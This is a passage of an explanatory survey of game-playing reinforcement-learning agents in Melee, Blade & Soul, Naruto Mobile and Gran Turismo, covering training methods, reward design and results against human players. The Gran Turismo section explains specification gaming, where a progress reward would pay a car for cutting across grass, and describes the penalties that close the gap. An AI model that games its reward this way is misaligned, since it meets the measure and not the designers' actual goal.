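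Imitation training does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. A small mistake can also put the agent in a situation that no recorded player faced, leaving it nothing to copy. Results against the built-in opponent vary widely. According to Hamelink, Eric Gu trained an imitation agent called HAL on three billion frames, and it won about 95% of its games as Fox against the hardest built-in Fox. Hamelink adapted Gu's design and trained agents on 16,384 games each. The agent trained only on games between two Foxes did best in that matchup. The others, which trained on more varied games, all won less than half their games, even after extra training on Fox.

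Other projects have used the recordings on different scales. The student project *Training Super Smash Bros. Melee Agents* began with 525 files and then added reinforcement learning. *MIMIC*, released in 2026, uses only imitation and started with a separate network for each of four characters.

In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained two networks, one with 10 million adjustable weights and the other with 75 million, on about 840,000 games. Each network can play all 26 characters and uses the last 256 frames, a little over four seconds, as input, whereas the 2017 agent had no memory.

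Their results also show that it matters which players an agent copies. After the first round of training, they gradually shifted both networks' training towards games won by higher-ranked players, and later used the larger network to train the smaller one. In a set of 152 games against other programs, the smaller network's win rate rose from 32.2% to 69.7% and the larger one's from 45.4% to 80.9%. The smaller network now won far more often than the larger one had before this extra training, although it was still slightly worse at predicting what players in general would do.

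### Self-play on a leash

Training can also start with imitation and continue with self-play. The agents in *Project Nabla* (2022) first copied tournament players and then played against themselves, with a reward for damage and knockouts.

Left alone, self-play would gradually erase the human style. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the imitation policy. If π₀ is the imitation policy and π the new one, the penalty in each situation is proportional to

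KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) ), summed over all actions a

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows quickly when the new policy often chooses something that the old one almost never did. With two possible actions, raising the probability of the first from 40% to 50% gives a divergence of 0.02, while raising it from 1% to 50% gives 1.6, about 80 times as much. The agent can therefore change how often it uses ordinary human moves with little penalty, but using a move that humans hardly ever make is only worthwhile if it brings a lot of reward.

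Self-play raised the share of lives that Project Nabla's Falco agent won against the hardest built-in opponent from under 30%, after imitation alone, to over 80%. The developers found that the weight on the penalty was extremely important. They trained only against the newest copy of the agent, and with some characters the policy collapsed into bad habits.

These agents had a delay of only two frames, or 33 milliseconds. After a little self-play, they still often behaved as if they had human reactions, presumably because they had copied human players. With more self-play, they used their speed more and became less human-like. Fast reactions are an easy way to earn reward, and nothing in the reward discourages them.

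Members of the public played these agents thousands of times through a Twitch channel, and some did not realise they were facing a program. This suggests that the agents had a human-like style, but not that they were highly skilled. Professionals and commentators who watched them thought the agents mostly looked like ordinary low-level players. They praised the agents' pressure on shielding opponents but found their off-stage play weak. These opinions were based on watching the agents, not on match scores.

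### Slippi-AI, Faynt and the effect of delay

Slippi-AI, Firoiu's successor to Phillip, also combines imitation with self-play, but its released agents have much longer delays. Janati and colleagues tested versions with delays of 18, 21 and 24 frames (300, 350 and 400 milliseconds), all slower than the average human reaction. Firoiu may already have been using such delays with Phillip. The Phillip documentation, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, names "delay18/FalcoBF" as the best human-like agent. If the 18 is a number of frames, that agent also waited 300 milliseconds.

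It is harder to establish how well Slippi-AI does against top players. In the README, vladfi1 mentions a video of the player Aklo facing the new bot, but gives neither a score nor a delay. Trained agents were not available at that point because vladfi1 did not want people using them in online matches. Later releases include agents that imitate particular professionals, such as Cody, Hax and Ginger, but beating one of these agents is not equivalent to beating the player it imitates.

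Slippi-AI's reward keeps the 2017 values for knockouts and damage and adds some smaller terms. According to Janati and colleagues, an agent loses 0.1 for every second it spends far off the stage and 0.02 for grabbing the ledge while a vulnerable opponent is on the stage side of it. It gains 0.001 for each unit of distance it moves towards the opponent. These terms probably discourage stalling. The last term would have given the 2017 agent at least some reason to approach the player who crouched and waited.

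Janati and colleagues used the same reward for Faynt's self-play, and their results suggest that a strong penalty for leaving the imitation policy can hold an agent back considerably. In the first run, they gave this penalty a weight of 0.1. After 45 hours, the smaller network won 6 of 34 games against Slippi-AI's Master agent, with both playing Fox, and none of 34 against the Grandmaster agent. They then continued training that network with a weight of 0.003, plus a second penalty of the same size for dropping actions that the imitation policy often took. After about 18 more hours, it beat the Grandmaster agent in all 24 games in which both sides played the same character. The weaker penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also doubled the time over which a reward loses half its value, from four seconds to eight, and removed the built-in opponent, among other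 changes.

The self-play used only games between two Foxes. The Grandmaster agent's 24 games covered twelve characters, so most of the gains must have carried over to characters never used in self-play. In 2017, a single network could hardly learn to play several characters. Faynt had learned all 26 by imitation before self-play, and self-play could then improve skills that all the characters share, such as when to attack.

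Faynt has no added delay because Janati and colleagues wanted the strongest agent they could build, and a delay would have weakened it. The table gives the smaller network's record in games where both sides played the same character, one the opponent was built to play.

| Opponent | Opponent's added delay | Games won by Faynt |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen Slippi-AI releases | 350 or 400 ms | 240 of 244 |
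| A private version of Slippi-AI | none | 68 of 68 |
| Seven agents from the original Phillip project | none | 238 of 238 |

The result in the first row reflects both skill and a head start of at least a third of a second on every exchange, and Janati and colleagues say they have not separated the two. In the second row, there is no difference in delay between the players. Before self-play, the same network had won 23 of its 68 games against that opponent, so self-play made it much stronger even without an advantage in delay. Some of that improvement may still have come from learning to use instant reactions better, because the network did all its self-play without a delay.

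The Phillip agents' games against Faynt give the best indication of how much skill the early program had beyond its speed. The agents lost every game to an opponent with no more delay than they had, although Faynt can change its input on every frame and the 2017 agent could do so only on every second frame. Instant reactions had been enough to trouble professionals in 2017, but they did not help against Faynt, which also had them and had learned from hundreds of thousands of human games.

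These benchmark games are all between programs, so they cannot show how Faynt would do against a professional. Janati and colleagues suggest training a single policy with an adjustable reaction delay. Professionals could then play the same agent at 0, 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds, and the change in their results would measure how much its reflexes help it.

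## Blade & Soul and Naruto Mobile: fighting agents in commercial games

NCSOFT, the South Korean company behind Blade & Soul, delayed its agents' actions by about a professional's reaction time. It then matched them against five professionals, two of them former world champions. The agents won 21 of 34 games, which Oh and colleagues report as a 62% win rate, but this figure combines three agents with very different records.

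### Guessing at the same time as the opponent

In a Blade & Soul duel, each player tries to reduce the other's health to zero within three minutes. The character has 44 skills, and the agent can also do nothing, which makes 45 options. On average, only about eight are available at a time, because a skill needs time to recharge after use, may require points the player has run out of, or may be usable only briefly after another skill. The agent also chooses among nine movements (eight directions or standing still) and two ways to face (towards the opponent or in the direction of travel), so it selects from about 144 combinations ten times a second.

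Because both players choose at once, an opponent can counter any fixed habit. Suppose the agent can use a skill that resists stuns or save it, while the opponent can try a stun or wait. The table shows the opponent's gain, using values invented for illustration. The opponent gains by waiting when the agent uses the skill, because the skill then has to recharge.

| | Agent resists | Agent holds back |
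|---|---|---|
| Opponent stuns | −1 | +1 |
| Opponent waits | +1 | 0 |

The opponent can gain 1 by always waiting if the agent always resists, or by always stunning if the agent never does. If the agent resists at random with probability p, a stun gains the opponent (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and waiting gains p. The two are equal when p is 1/3, and the opponent then gains only 1/3 on average whatever it does. Oh and colleagues wanted their agents' play over the whole duel to approximate a Nash equilibrium, which is a stable pair of strategies like the even mix in rock-paper-scissors.

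### Three styles from one reward

The basic reward has two parts:

r = r_win + r_health

r_health = (change in the agent's health) − (change in the opponent's health)

Health runs from 0 to 10. The agent also receives +10 at the end for a win and −10 for a loss. An agent that wins with 4 points of health left has lost 6 and taken 10 from its opponent, so its total reward before discounting is 10 − 6 + 10 = 14.

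Oh and colleagues then shaped this reward in three ways to produce an aggressive, a balanced and a defensive agent.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per time step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |

The time penalty is small next to the reward for winning. With a discount factor of 0.995, all the future time penalties together can never cost the aggressive agent more than

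0.008 / (1 − 0.995) = 1.6

which is the same as losing 16% of its health. Yet the styles came out very different. The aggressive agent's duels lasted 67 seconds on average, the balanced agent's 92 and the defensive agent's 180. Since a duel ends after 180 seconds, almost all of the defensive agent's duels must have run out the clock.

### One opponent pool for three agents

NCSOFT had already run into the same problem that Firoiu had with Melee's built-in opponent. Lee Kyung-jong, who heads an NCSOFT research centre, recalls in The Asia Business Daily's *Simulation Training Makes Even Pro Gamers Sweat* that an agent had learned to beat scripted opponents but could not respond at all to humans who fought differently.

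To give their agents more varied opponents than ordinary self-play offers, Oh and colleagues trained the three styles at the same time and drew each agent's opponents from a pool shared by all three. Each learner added a copy of its network to the pool at regular intervals, for example every 10,000 updates. At first, 80% of the opponents were recent copies, which helped the agents adapt quickly. That share fell to 10% during training so that the agents would not forget how to beat older opponents.

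To test the shared pool, the researchers trained three more agents with the same style rewards but gave each its own pool. All six trained for about six days. Each agent then played 7,000 games against separately trained agents of the other two styles. The shared-pool agents had faced those styles in training, but not those particular opponents.

| Win rate | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive | Reported average |
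|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 64.8% | 79.6% | 75.3% | 73.6% |
| Separate pools | 64.7% | 72.1% | 56.5% | 64.4% |

(The three shared-pool figures in fact average 73.2%.) The defensive agent gained almost 19 percentage points from the shared pool, while the aggressive agent gained almost nothing. Oh and colleagues explain that when one side attacks, the other has to fight back. An agent that attacks constantly therefore has much the same kind of fight with every opponent, however varied the pool.

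With 7,000 games per agent, chance in the matches accounts for only about one percentage point either way. But the researchers trained one agent of each kind, and a second training run might have given a different gap. The test also used only styles that the shared-pool agents had practised against, so it does not show how they would handle something as strange as the crouch that beat the Melee agent.

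### Skipping data that teaches little

Two further changes made learning faster. First, Oh and colleagues removed data from steps where the player could only do nothing. Doing nothing is the most common choice in records of human play. Sometimes players do it on purpose, to save a skill for later, but at other times they are stunned or have no skill available, so there is no decision to learn from. Without these forced steps taking up room, the network's memory also covered a longer stretch of the fight.

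The researchers measured the effect of leaving out the forced steps against the game's built-in opponent, which plays about as well as the top 20% of human players. Without those steps, the agent reached an 80% win rate after 70,000 training steps, compared with 170,000 when they were included. It also reached 90% in half as many training steps.

The second change concerns movement. A character barely moves in a tenth of a second, so a single choice of direction has almost no effect on the fight. An untrained agent that picks among nine movements at random will rarely keep to one of them long enough to get anywhere. The chance that it repeats its first choice nine more times is

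(1/9)⁹ ≈ 1 in 390 million

Oh and colleagues made the agent keep each movement for a fixed number of steps while it still chose skills every tenth of a second. They tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps, and 10 worked best. The agent learned to approach and retreat, whereas without this change its movement never got better than random. The drawback is that once the agent starts walking in one direction, it cannot turn for a full second, which is slower than a human.

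### How much 21 wins in 34 games can show

Yuntae Son, the 2017 world champion, and Shingyeom Kim, who won in 2015 and 2016, tested the agents in private. They could play as many games against each style as they liked. The agents then played in public at the 2018 world championship, held in a Seoul handball stadium on 15 September (Baek 2018, *NCSOFT dives deep into AI technology*). They faced three other professionals: Nicholas Parkinson from Europe, Shen Haoran from China and Sungjin Choi from South Korea. The table gives the agents' wins first.

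| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 5–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 | 8–4 |
| Second tester | 4–0 | 2–4 | 4–1 | 10–5 |
| Live event | 2–0 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 3–4 |
| Total | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 | 21–13 |

Without the aggressive agent's games, the record is 10 wins in 22.

A confidence interval shows how much such counts leave open. For a 95% interval, the Wilson method keeps every true win rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p. With n games, an observed rate of w and z = 1.96, the limits are

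( w + z²/2n ± z √( w(1 − w)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 21 wins in 34 games, w is 0.618, and this becomes

(0.618 + 0.056 ± 0.173) / 1.113 = 0.45 to 0.76

The cruder method taught in many textbooks calculates the standard deviation from the observed rate alone. It fails with small counts. For 11 wins in 12 games, it gives an upper limit of 107% for the win rate.

The interval for all 34 games is therefore 45% to 76%. It includes 50%, so the overall win rate is consistent with the agents being no better than the professionals. The interval is 65% to 99% for the aggressive agent alone and 27% to 65% for the other two combined. For the three wins in seven at the live event, it is 16% to 75%.

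The gap between the styles is probably real. If all three agents had been equally strong, the aggressive one would have had about a 1 in 110 chance of taking at least 11 of the 21 wins in its 12 games. That result is less striking because the agent was singled out as the best of three after the games were played. All these figures also treat the games as independent, which is doubtful because testers could choose when to stop, and quitting after finally winning affects the record differently from quitting in frustration.

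### Equal terms, except for fatigue

Oh and colleagues took more care over fairness than the first Melee project had. Besides the 230-millisecond delay, they had both sides play the Destroyer, a close-combat class, with the skill selection most players use. The agent received only information that a human player could get, although it had exact values for all of it at once.

None of this limits how long the agent can fight without a break. In an interview after the private tests, the researchers learned that human players often need short breaks between exchanges, which the aggressive agent never allowed. Some of its success may therefore have come from tiring its opponents.

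The agents' games against another program support this reading. Oh and colleagues had each of the three play 1,000 games against an agent trained by ordinary self-play, which cannot get tired. The aggressive agent, which had done best against humans, did slightly worse than the others, winning 59.5% of its games compared with 63.8% for the balanced agent and 63.2% for the defensive one. Fatigue is not the only possible explanation. Professionals may have had less practice against constant attack, and the close-range class may have suited the aggressive style. A rule that forced both sides apart every ten seconds would help separate these explanations.

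The agent did all its learning in the two weeks of training, though its network retains information from earlier moments of a duel. The Asia Business Daily also describes the agent as learning from its opponent in real time, which would be a large advantage in a long series, but Oh and colleagues do not report this.

### Naruto Mobile: one network and 400 characters

The Blade & Soul agents had to master a single class, fighting opponents of that same class. Naruto Mobile, a fighting game from the Chinese company Tencent, has more than 400 characters and over 100 million registered players. Matches last at most 60 seconds, according to *Breaking the mold* (2024), and before each one the player picks a character, an extra skill and a creature to summon.

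*Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes Shūkai, an agent Tencent trained to play Naruto Mobile. The game has more than 400 characters, and 400 characters make 160,000 possible pairings. Instead of running a separate network for each character, Tencent trained a single network on 50 of them.

A network can learn a separate response for each character it meets in training, which leaves it with no learned response to a new one. Zhang and colleagues compared three designs. The first received labels identifying both characters and their skills, along with numbers such as health, recharge times and the area an attack covers. The second received labels for its own character but only numbers for the opponent. The third received only numbers for both.

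The design with all the labels was strongest against familiar opponents, but its rating fell by 36% against unfamiliar ones, while the ratings of the other two hardly changed. An agent given only an attack's area and duration has to learn to avoid attacks of that shape, and this works equally well against a character it has never faced. Tencent released the second design as a compromise.

Zhang and colleagues trained Shūkai on 13% of the characters and showed that it can fight against unfamiliar ones. This is easier than playing as an unfamiliar character, so the experiment does not fully support their description of the agent as consistently competent with all characters.

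As in Blade & Soul, training used a deliberate variety of opponents. The main agent trained alongside one agent that only looked for its weaknesses and another that played everyone. The second of these used the design with all the labels, so it quickly became a strong opponent. The main agent also played more games against opponents it struggled to beat. In the simplest version of this rule, each opponent is chosen in proportion to a weight, which is the main agent's chance of losing to it. If the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and it plays them in 7%, 36% and 57% of its games.

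After 70 hours, this mixture of designs had produced an agent rated 22% higher than one from a league in which every agent had the same design. This percentage is hard to interpret because the ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, where only the difference between two scores has a meaning. On the usual scale, a player rated 22% higher than an opponent wins about 78% of the time if the ratings are 1,220 and 1,000, but about 93% of the time if they are 2,440 and 2,000.

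### Making the agent beatable

Tencent wanted a training partner for ordinary players, who soon lose interest in an opponent they cannot beat. Players may meet either Shūkai or another person in a match. Zhang and colleagues therefore also wanted to avoid strange or illogical behaviour, which could reveal that players were facing an agent, as well as put them off.

The researchers made the agent decide less often, so that its reaction speed was closer to a human's, and created three difficulty levels. At the easier levels, the agent has a longer delay and is less likely to carry out the action it chose. Records of human games suggested that most players are balanced, cautious or aggressive, so the researchers wrote a reward for each style, much as NCSOFT had done. The aggressive reward gives most weight to the opponent's health, and the cautious one to the agent's own health and resources.

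The agents played only partly like humans. Zhang and colleagues compared more than 120,000 of the agents' games with those of experienced players. The agents timed their defensive skills more precisely, made fewer errors and relied less on ordinary attacks. Agents of every style, including the aggressive one, were more cautious than people at the start of a match.

Shūkai has played more than 500 million matches against the public, far more than in any exhibition. But Tencent used it mainly in the lower half of the ranking, with scores up to 1,299 out of 2,599, so these matches are weak evidence of how it would do against the best players. As people practised against the agent over 30 days, the beginner level's rating fell by 9% and the intermediate level's also fell, while the advanced level's held steady.

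Zhang and colleagues take the falling ratings as evidence that the agent makes players better. But players may just have learned Shūkai's particular patterns of play, which would help them much less against other people. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could check whether players who had often faced the agent do better against other people than similar players who had not. The commercial result is clearer, since the share of players who came back later rose by 4% on average with the agent in the game.

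### Agents built for variety

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, doubt that the Naruto Mobile method would carry over to traditional fighting games, because each skill in Naruto Mobile needs only one button. Special moves in Street Fighter II, the game they used, require an exact sequence of inputs. They varied the rewards to train different agents, including defensive, cowardly and beginner types, and had a language model choose each player's next opponent based on the player's record and comments.

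Six people tried the system and on average enjoyed it more than randomly chosen opponents. Wang and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because there were so few participants. Their agents won 8 of 12 games against an earlier program (95% Wilson interval for the win rate: 39% to 86%). The agents were strong at close range but weak against opponents who kept away and fired projectiles, so a player who noticed this could probably beat them easily.

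Different rewards don't always produce different styles. Halina and Guzdial (2022), in *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, wrote an aggressive, a balanced and a counter-attacking reward for a simple research game, and all three agents learned to open with the same uppercut. They had trained against an opponent that acted at random, so they had little need to learn anything subtler, whereas the Blade & Soul agents trained against each other.

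Halina and Guzdial then rewarded difference directly. A second network tried to guess which of three agents had chosen a given action, and each agent earned

log D − log(1/3)

where D is the probability that the guesser gave to that agent. The reward is 0 if the guesser has no idea and about 1.1 if it is certain. After further training on winning alone, these agents took 60 of 90 games from the agents with hand-written rewards. One of them used the same low kick in almost every situation, which made it easy to tell apart from the others but hardly an interesting opponent. No humans played against any of the six.

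More recently, *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) trained a single network to fight in 20 styles, such as using traps or a particular weapon. The network receives the requested style as part of its input. The paper compared it on five of these styles with specialist agents, each trained on only one style, and the specialists did not always do better.

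## Gran Turismo time trials: driving alone faster than the best humans

A time trial has no opponent whose unfamiliar style of play could cause the agent to make mistakes. Polyphony Digital, the studio behind Gran Turismo, runs online competitions in which everyone drives the same car on the same track, so researchers can compare an agent's lap times with those of tens of thousands of people.

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021) compared an agent's time-trial results with those of human players and reported that it was the first to beat every human time in the data.

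### Paying for progress instead of lap time

The goal is a short lap, but lap time, like a knockout in Melee, is a rare reward. At ten decisions a second, the agent would receive it only once in more than 700 decisions. Fuchs and colleagues paid for progress instead. At each step, they found the point on the track's centre line nearest to the car and measured how far along the line it was. The reward was the distance gained since the previous step:

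r = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

A car that advances further along the centre line each second finishes the lap sooner, so maximising progress is nearly the same as minimising lap time when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The discount factors, 0.98 and 0.982, halve the value of a reward that is three and a half to four seconds away. This gives the agents less reason to brake, because braking loses progress immediately and regains it later. Without a further penalty, the agents did not brake for sharp curves and scraped along the walls instead.

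A penalty for touching a wall worked when it was proportional to the square of the car's speed, so that hitting a wall at twice the speed quadrupled the penalty. A small fixed penalty did not change how the agents drove, and a large one made them brake to a standstill to avoid touching a wall.

### Three settings and four consoles

The agent received its speed and acceleration, its angle to the centre line, the distance to the track's edge in 13 directions, and the curvature of the road at ten points up to 2.8 seconds ahead. Its small policy network had two hidden layers of 256 units. Four PlayStation 4 consoles ran 20 cars each in real time. In the first setting, all three training runs beat the fastest human after 56 to 73 hours, when the cars had driven about 946,000 kilometres on average.

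| Setting | Agent (s) | Fastest human (s) | Margin (s) | Human players | Built-in driver (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Audi TT Cup | 75.913 | 76.062 | 0.149 | 52,303 | 86.899 |
| B: Mazda Demio, same track layout | 99.408 | 99.445 | 0.037 | 28,083 | 112.075 |
| C: Audi TT Cup, harder track | 126.701 | 127.319 | 0.618 | 52,335 | 134.252 |

Margins this small are normal between top racing drivers, but the agent was very consistent. Over ten laps in setting A, its times had a standard deviation of 0.015 seconds, compared with 0.48 for an invited driver from the top 1% of players. The agent's lead of 0.149 seconds was about ten times its own standard deviation. If it was equally consistent in the Mazda, its lead in setting B was only about two and a half times its standard deviation.

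Precision seems to explain much of the agent's advantage. An expert who raced in two of the settings told Fuchs and colleagues that he could drive the agent's line too, but would hit the wall in 999 of 1,000 attempts. When the researchers limited how far the agent could move the steering and pedals between frames, based on what a person can do with a real wheel, its lap times hardly changed.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each setting. To test how well the skill transferred, they ran the fastest agent from setting A under new conditions without retraining it. In the Mazda, it finished the lap but sometimes overshot sharp corners. In its original Audi on the track from setting C, it got stuck in the hairpin and never finished, whereas a human who can set a record on one track can at least complete a lap of another.

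Delays also slowed the agent, which normally reacted in about 4 milliseconds. An extra 20 milliseconds made almost no difference, but 100 added 1.4 seconds to its lap time and 150 added more than six.

In April 2020, a game update changed the Audi's handling, so lap times from the old and new versions were not comparable. After five days of training on the new version, the agent lapped setting A's track in 74.686 seconds, while the fastest of 71,005 human players took 74.775.

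### What Gran Turismo Sophy could see and control

The agent built by Wurman and colleagues, named Gran Turismo Sophy, had a much fuller description of the road. It received 60 points along each edge of the track and 60 along the centre line, each with three coordinates measured from the car's own position:

3 lines × 60 points × 3 coordinates = 540 numbers

The points always covered about the next six seconds of travel, so they stretched about 330 metres ahead at 200 kilometres an hour and about 83 metres at 50. They came from a stored map, so they included the road beyond a crest or around a blind bend, which a human driver has to remember. The agent also received the angle at which each tyre was slipping and the slope of the road.

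The agent set the steering and a combined throttle and brake control ten times a second. Wurman and colleagues found no substantial gain from higher rates, up to 60 times a second. Unlike human players, the agent could not change gear, adjust the traction control or shift the balance between front and rear brakes. This was probably a small handicap, since Fuchs and colleagues note that experienced players mostly prefer to change gear themselves.

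### How QR-SAC learns

Wurman and colleagues trained the agent with a new algorithm, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC). It makes two changes to soft actor-critic, the method Fuchs and colleagues had used.

Like the 2017 Melee agent's training, soft actor-critic includes a term that favours randomness. It maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ − α log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ], summed over all steps t

The second term is large when the policy picks an action it gave a low probability. The weight α was 0.01. The policy outputs a mean and a spread for each of its two actions and samples each action from that distribution.

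The critic estimates Q(s, a), as in Q-learning. Because steering is continuous, the algorithm can calculate how the estimate would change if the wheel turned slightly further, and it adjusts the policy to raise the estimate. If the critic's estimate for an action is too high, the policy will favour that action, so the algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate.

The first change concerns how the critics learn. Where the Q-learning target contains one actual reward, QR-SAC adds up the rewards over N steps before it falls back on an estimate:

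y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rᴺ₋₁ + γᴺQ(sᴺ, a′)

The full version also includes the randomness bonus at the last step. Suppose the agent brakes too late and runs off the road 3.5 seconds, or 35 decisions, later. Information about this outcome has to pass back through 35 successive estimates to reach the braking decision when N = 1, but only seven when N = 5. The drawback is that the stored rewards come from an older policy, which might have acted differently from the current one during those steps. Wurman and colleagues made no correction for this and still found that longer returns helped greatly.

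The second change makes each critic predict a range of outcomes instead of one average. It produces 32 numbers, called quantiles, which divide the possible outcomes into equally likely parts. Suppose braking very late leads to a return of 60 nine times out of ten and to a crash, with a return of 20, the other time. An ordinary critic would learn the average, 56, which never occurs, while a quantile critic would learn 20 for its lowest three numbers and 60 for the other 29.

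To train the number for quantile τ, the algorithm compares it with a target and calls the difference δ. The loss is

| τ − 1(δ < 0) | × L(δ)

where 1(δ < 0) is 1 if the target is below the prediction and 0 otherwise, and L is an error measure that grows with the square of small differences and in proportion to large ones. For τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high. The prediction therefore rises until only about a tenth of the outcomes are above it.

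The quantiles give the critic more to learn from each piece of experience, and Wurman and colleagues wanted the critic to better represent how much a race can vary. The quantiles don't make the policy more cautious, because it still aims for the highest average return.

### The price of a shortcut

A reward for progress alone invites the agent to leave the track. Imagine a hairpin whose centre line is 120 metres long, with 60 metres of grass between its two ends, and a car that travels at 30 metres a second on either surface. The road takes four seconds and earns 120. The grass takes two seconds and earns the same 120, because the car ends up at the same point on the centre line. In the other two seconds, the car drives another 60 metres down the road:

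Staying on the road: 120

Cutting across: 120 + 60 = 180

This is a small case of specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The usual remedy is a penalty for leaving the track. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes a later agent whose penalty was 10 times its speed multiplied by the time it spent off course. With speed in metres a second, the penalty for the shortcut would be 10 × 30 × 2 = 600, which leaves a total of −420.

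Wurman and colleagues also gave no reward for progress made while the car was off course. In this example that would be enough, because the shortcut would then earn only 60. But a car can still gain by leaving the course. If it runs wide at 50 metres a second for a fifth of a second, it loses 10 metres of rewarded progress. If this lets it carry an extra 2 metres a second down a ten-second straight, it gains 20 metres, worth about 12 after discounting. The researchers therefore added a penalty for time off course, proportional to the square of the car's speed.

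The agent received a similar penalty for touching walls, and another when its tyres slid in a different direction from the one they pointed in, which makes a car hard to control. On the very fast Sarthe track, squaring the speed produced such large penalties that the researchers made the off-course penalty proportional to speed instead and dropped the tyre penalty.

People set all these weights by hand, which is slow work. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simple moon-landing game. Those who lacked a score for how well their reward matched an expert's preferences changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards hit the landing pad only 20% of the time. Those who had the score made almost as many changes (44), but their agents succeeded 63% of the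 time. For Gran Turismo 7, the same researchers learned rewards from preferences between pairs of drives, and *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a language model to write the reward code.

### Three champions and thousands of other players

In July 2021, three leading drivers each tried to beat Sophy's time on one track. Igor Fraga had already won the FIA Gran Turismo Nations Cup, Valerio Gallo won it later that year, and Emily Jones had competed for Audi's team in the 2020 manufacturers' series.

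| Track | Driver | Driver's best (s) | Sophy (s) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 s (1.4%) |
| Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 s (0.2%) |
| Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 s (0.9%) |

Each row compares the agent with a single person, so the margins could differ because of the drivers as much as the tracks. Comparing the agent with thousands of players removes most of that doubt. Wurman and colleagues recorded 100 of the agent's laps on each track. On Seaside, all 100 were faster than the best lap by any of more than 12,000 players, and on Sarthe, all 100 beat the best lap by any of almost 9,000. On Maggiore, the agent's average lap was about equal to the best human lap. Maggiore also had the most players, and a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional lap.

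Sophy gained most of its time in the hardest corners. On Sarthe, Fraga often braked later than the agent and briefly gained on it, but he then had to brake for longer and left the corner more slowly. Jones noticed the same thing at the first turn of her track. Fraga said the agent could enter a corner faster without losing speed on the way out, using lines that drivers had never realised were possible. Some of those lines may be usable only because the agent drives so precisely.

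The agent learned to get round the track within a few hours and was faster than 95% of the players within a day or two. It then trained for at least nine more days to gain tenths of a second. By that point it had driven for more than 45,000 hours, or over five years. In all 15 training runs on Maggiore, it became faster than the best human, usually within ten days, although the slowest run took 25.

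### Which parts of the method mattered

Wurman and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method one at a time on Maggiore. The table gives average lap times over five training runs.

| Version | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with returns over 5 steps | 114.47 |
| Returns over 3 steps | 114.86 |
| Returns over 1 step | 115.95 |
| No quantiles (ordinary soft actor-critic) | 115.16 |
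| No off-course penalty | 115.07 |
| Fixed cost for every step | Over 130 |

The baseline's average matched Gallo's 114.466 seconds, so any of these changes would probably have kept the agent from winning on Maggiore. Agents trained with seven- or nine-step returns were about a tenth of a second faster than the baseline, and the researchers later switched to seven steps.

The last row supports the decision to reward progress. A fixed penalty per step is closer to the real goal, since the fastest lap has the fewest steps, but the agent learned badly from it. Removing the off-course penalty made the agent 0.6 seconds slower, and it stayed within the track limits on only 90% of its laps, compared with 98% for the baseline.

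Reaction time mattered little. When Wurman and colleagues retrained the agent with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, all three versions still achieved superhuman lap times on Maggiore. The earlier agent had lost 1.4 seconds with a 100-millisecond delay, but it had never trained with one. The Melee agents, by contrast, became much weaker when their developers added delays. On an empty track, a driver who knows the car's speed and last few inputs can predict where it will be a quarter of a second later.

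### Driving from the camera

Both agents had exact data on the shape of the road. Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021) tried to replace that data with the image on the screen in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Training had two phases. First, the game's built-in driver covered 50 laps with random disturbances added to its controls, which produced about 630,000 images from all over the track. A network learned to estimate 27 measurements from each image, such as the distance to the track's edges and the curvature ahead. In the second phase, a policy learned to drive by reinforcement learning, using 64 numbers from inside that network along with speed, acceleration and a few other values taken directly from the game.

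This agent drove the Mazda on the track from setting B, so its times are directly comparable with the earlier ones. It lapped in 102.717 seconds, which put it in the top 10% of about 28,000 players but 3.3 seconds behind the agent that used exact measurements. Driving from images may explain only part of that gap, since the images reached the agent 67 milliseconds late, and Imamura and colleagues trained with one car on one console, while Fuchs and colleagues had used 80 cars on four consoles.

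Vasco and colleagues closed the gap. Their policy received a colour image of only 64 × 64 pixels and 17 values that sensors on a real car could supply, including speed, acceleration and recent steering. The main change was to the critic, which received map points like Sophy's instead of the image.

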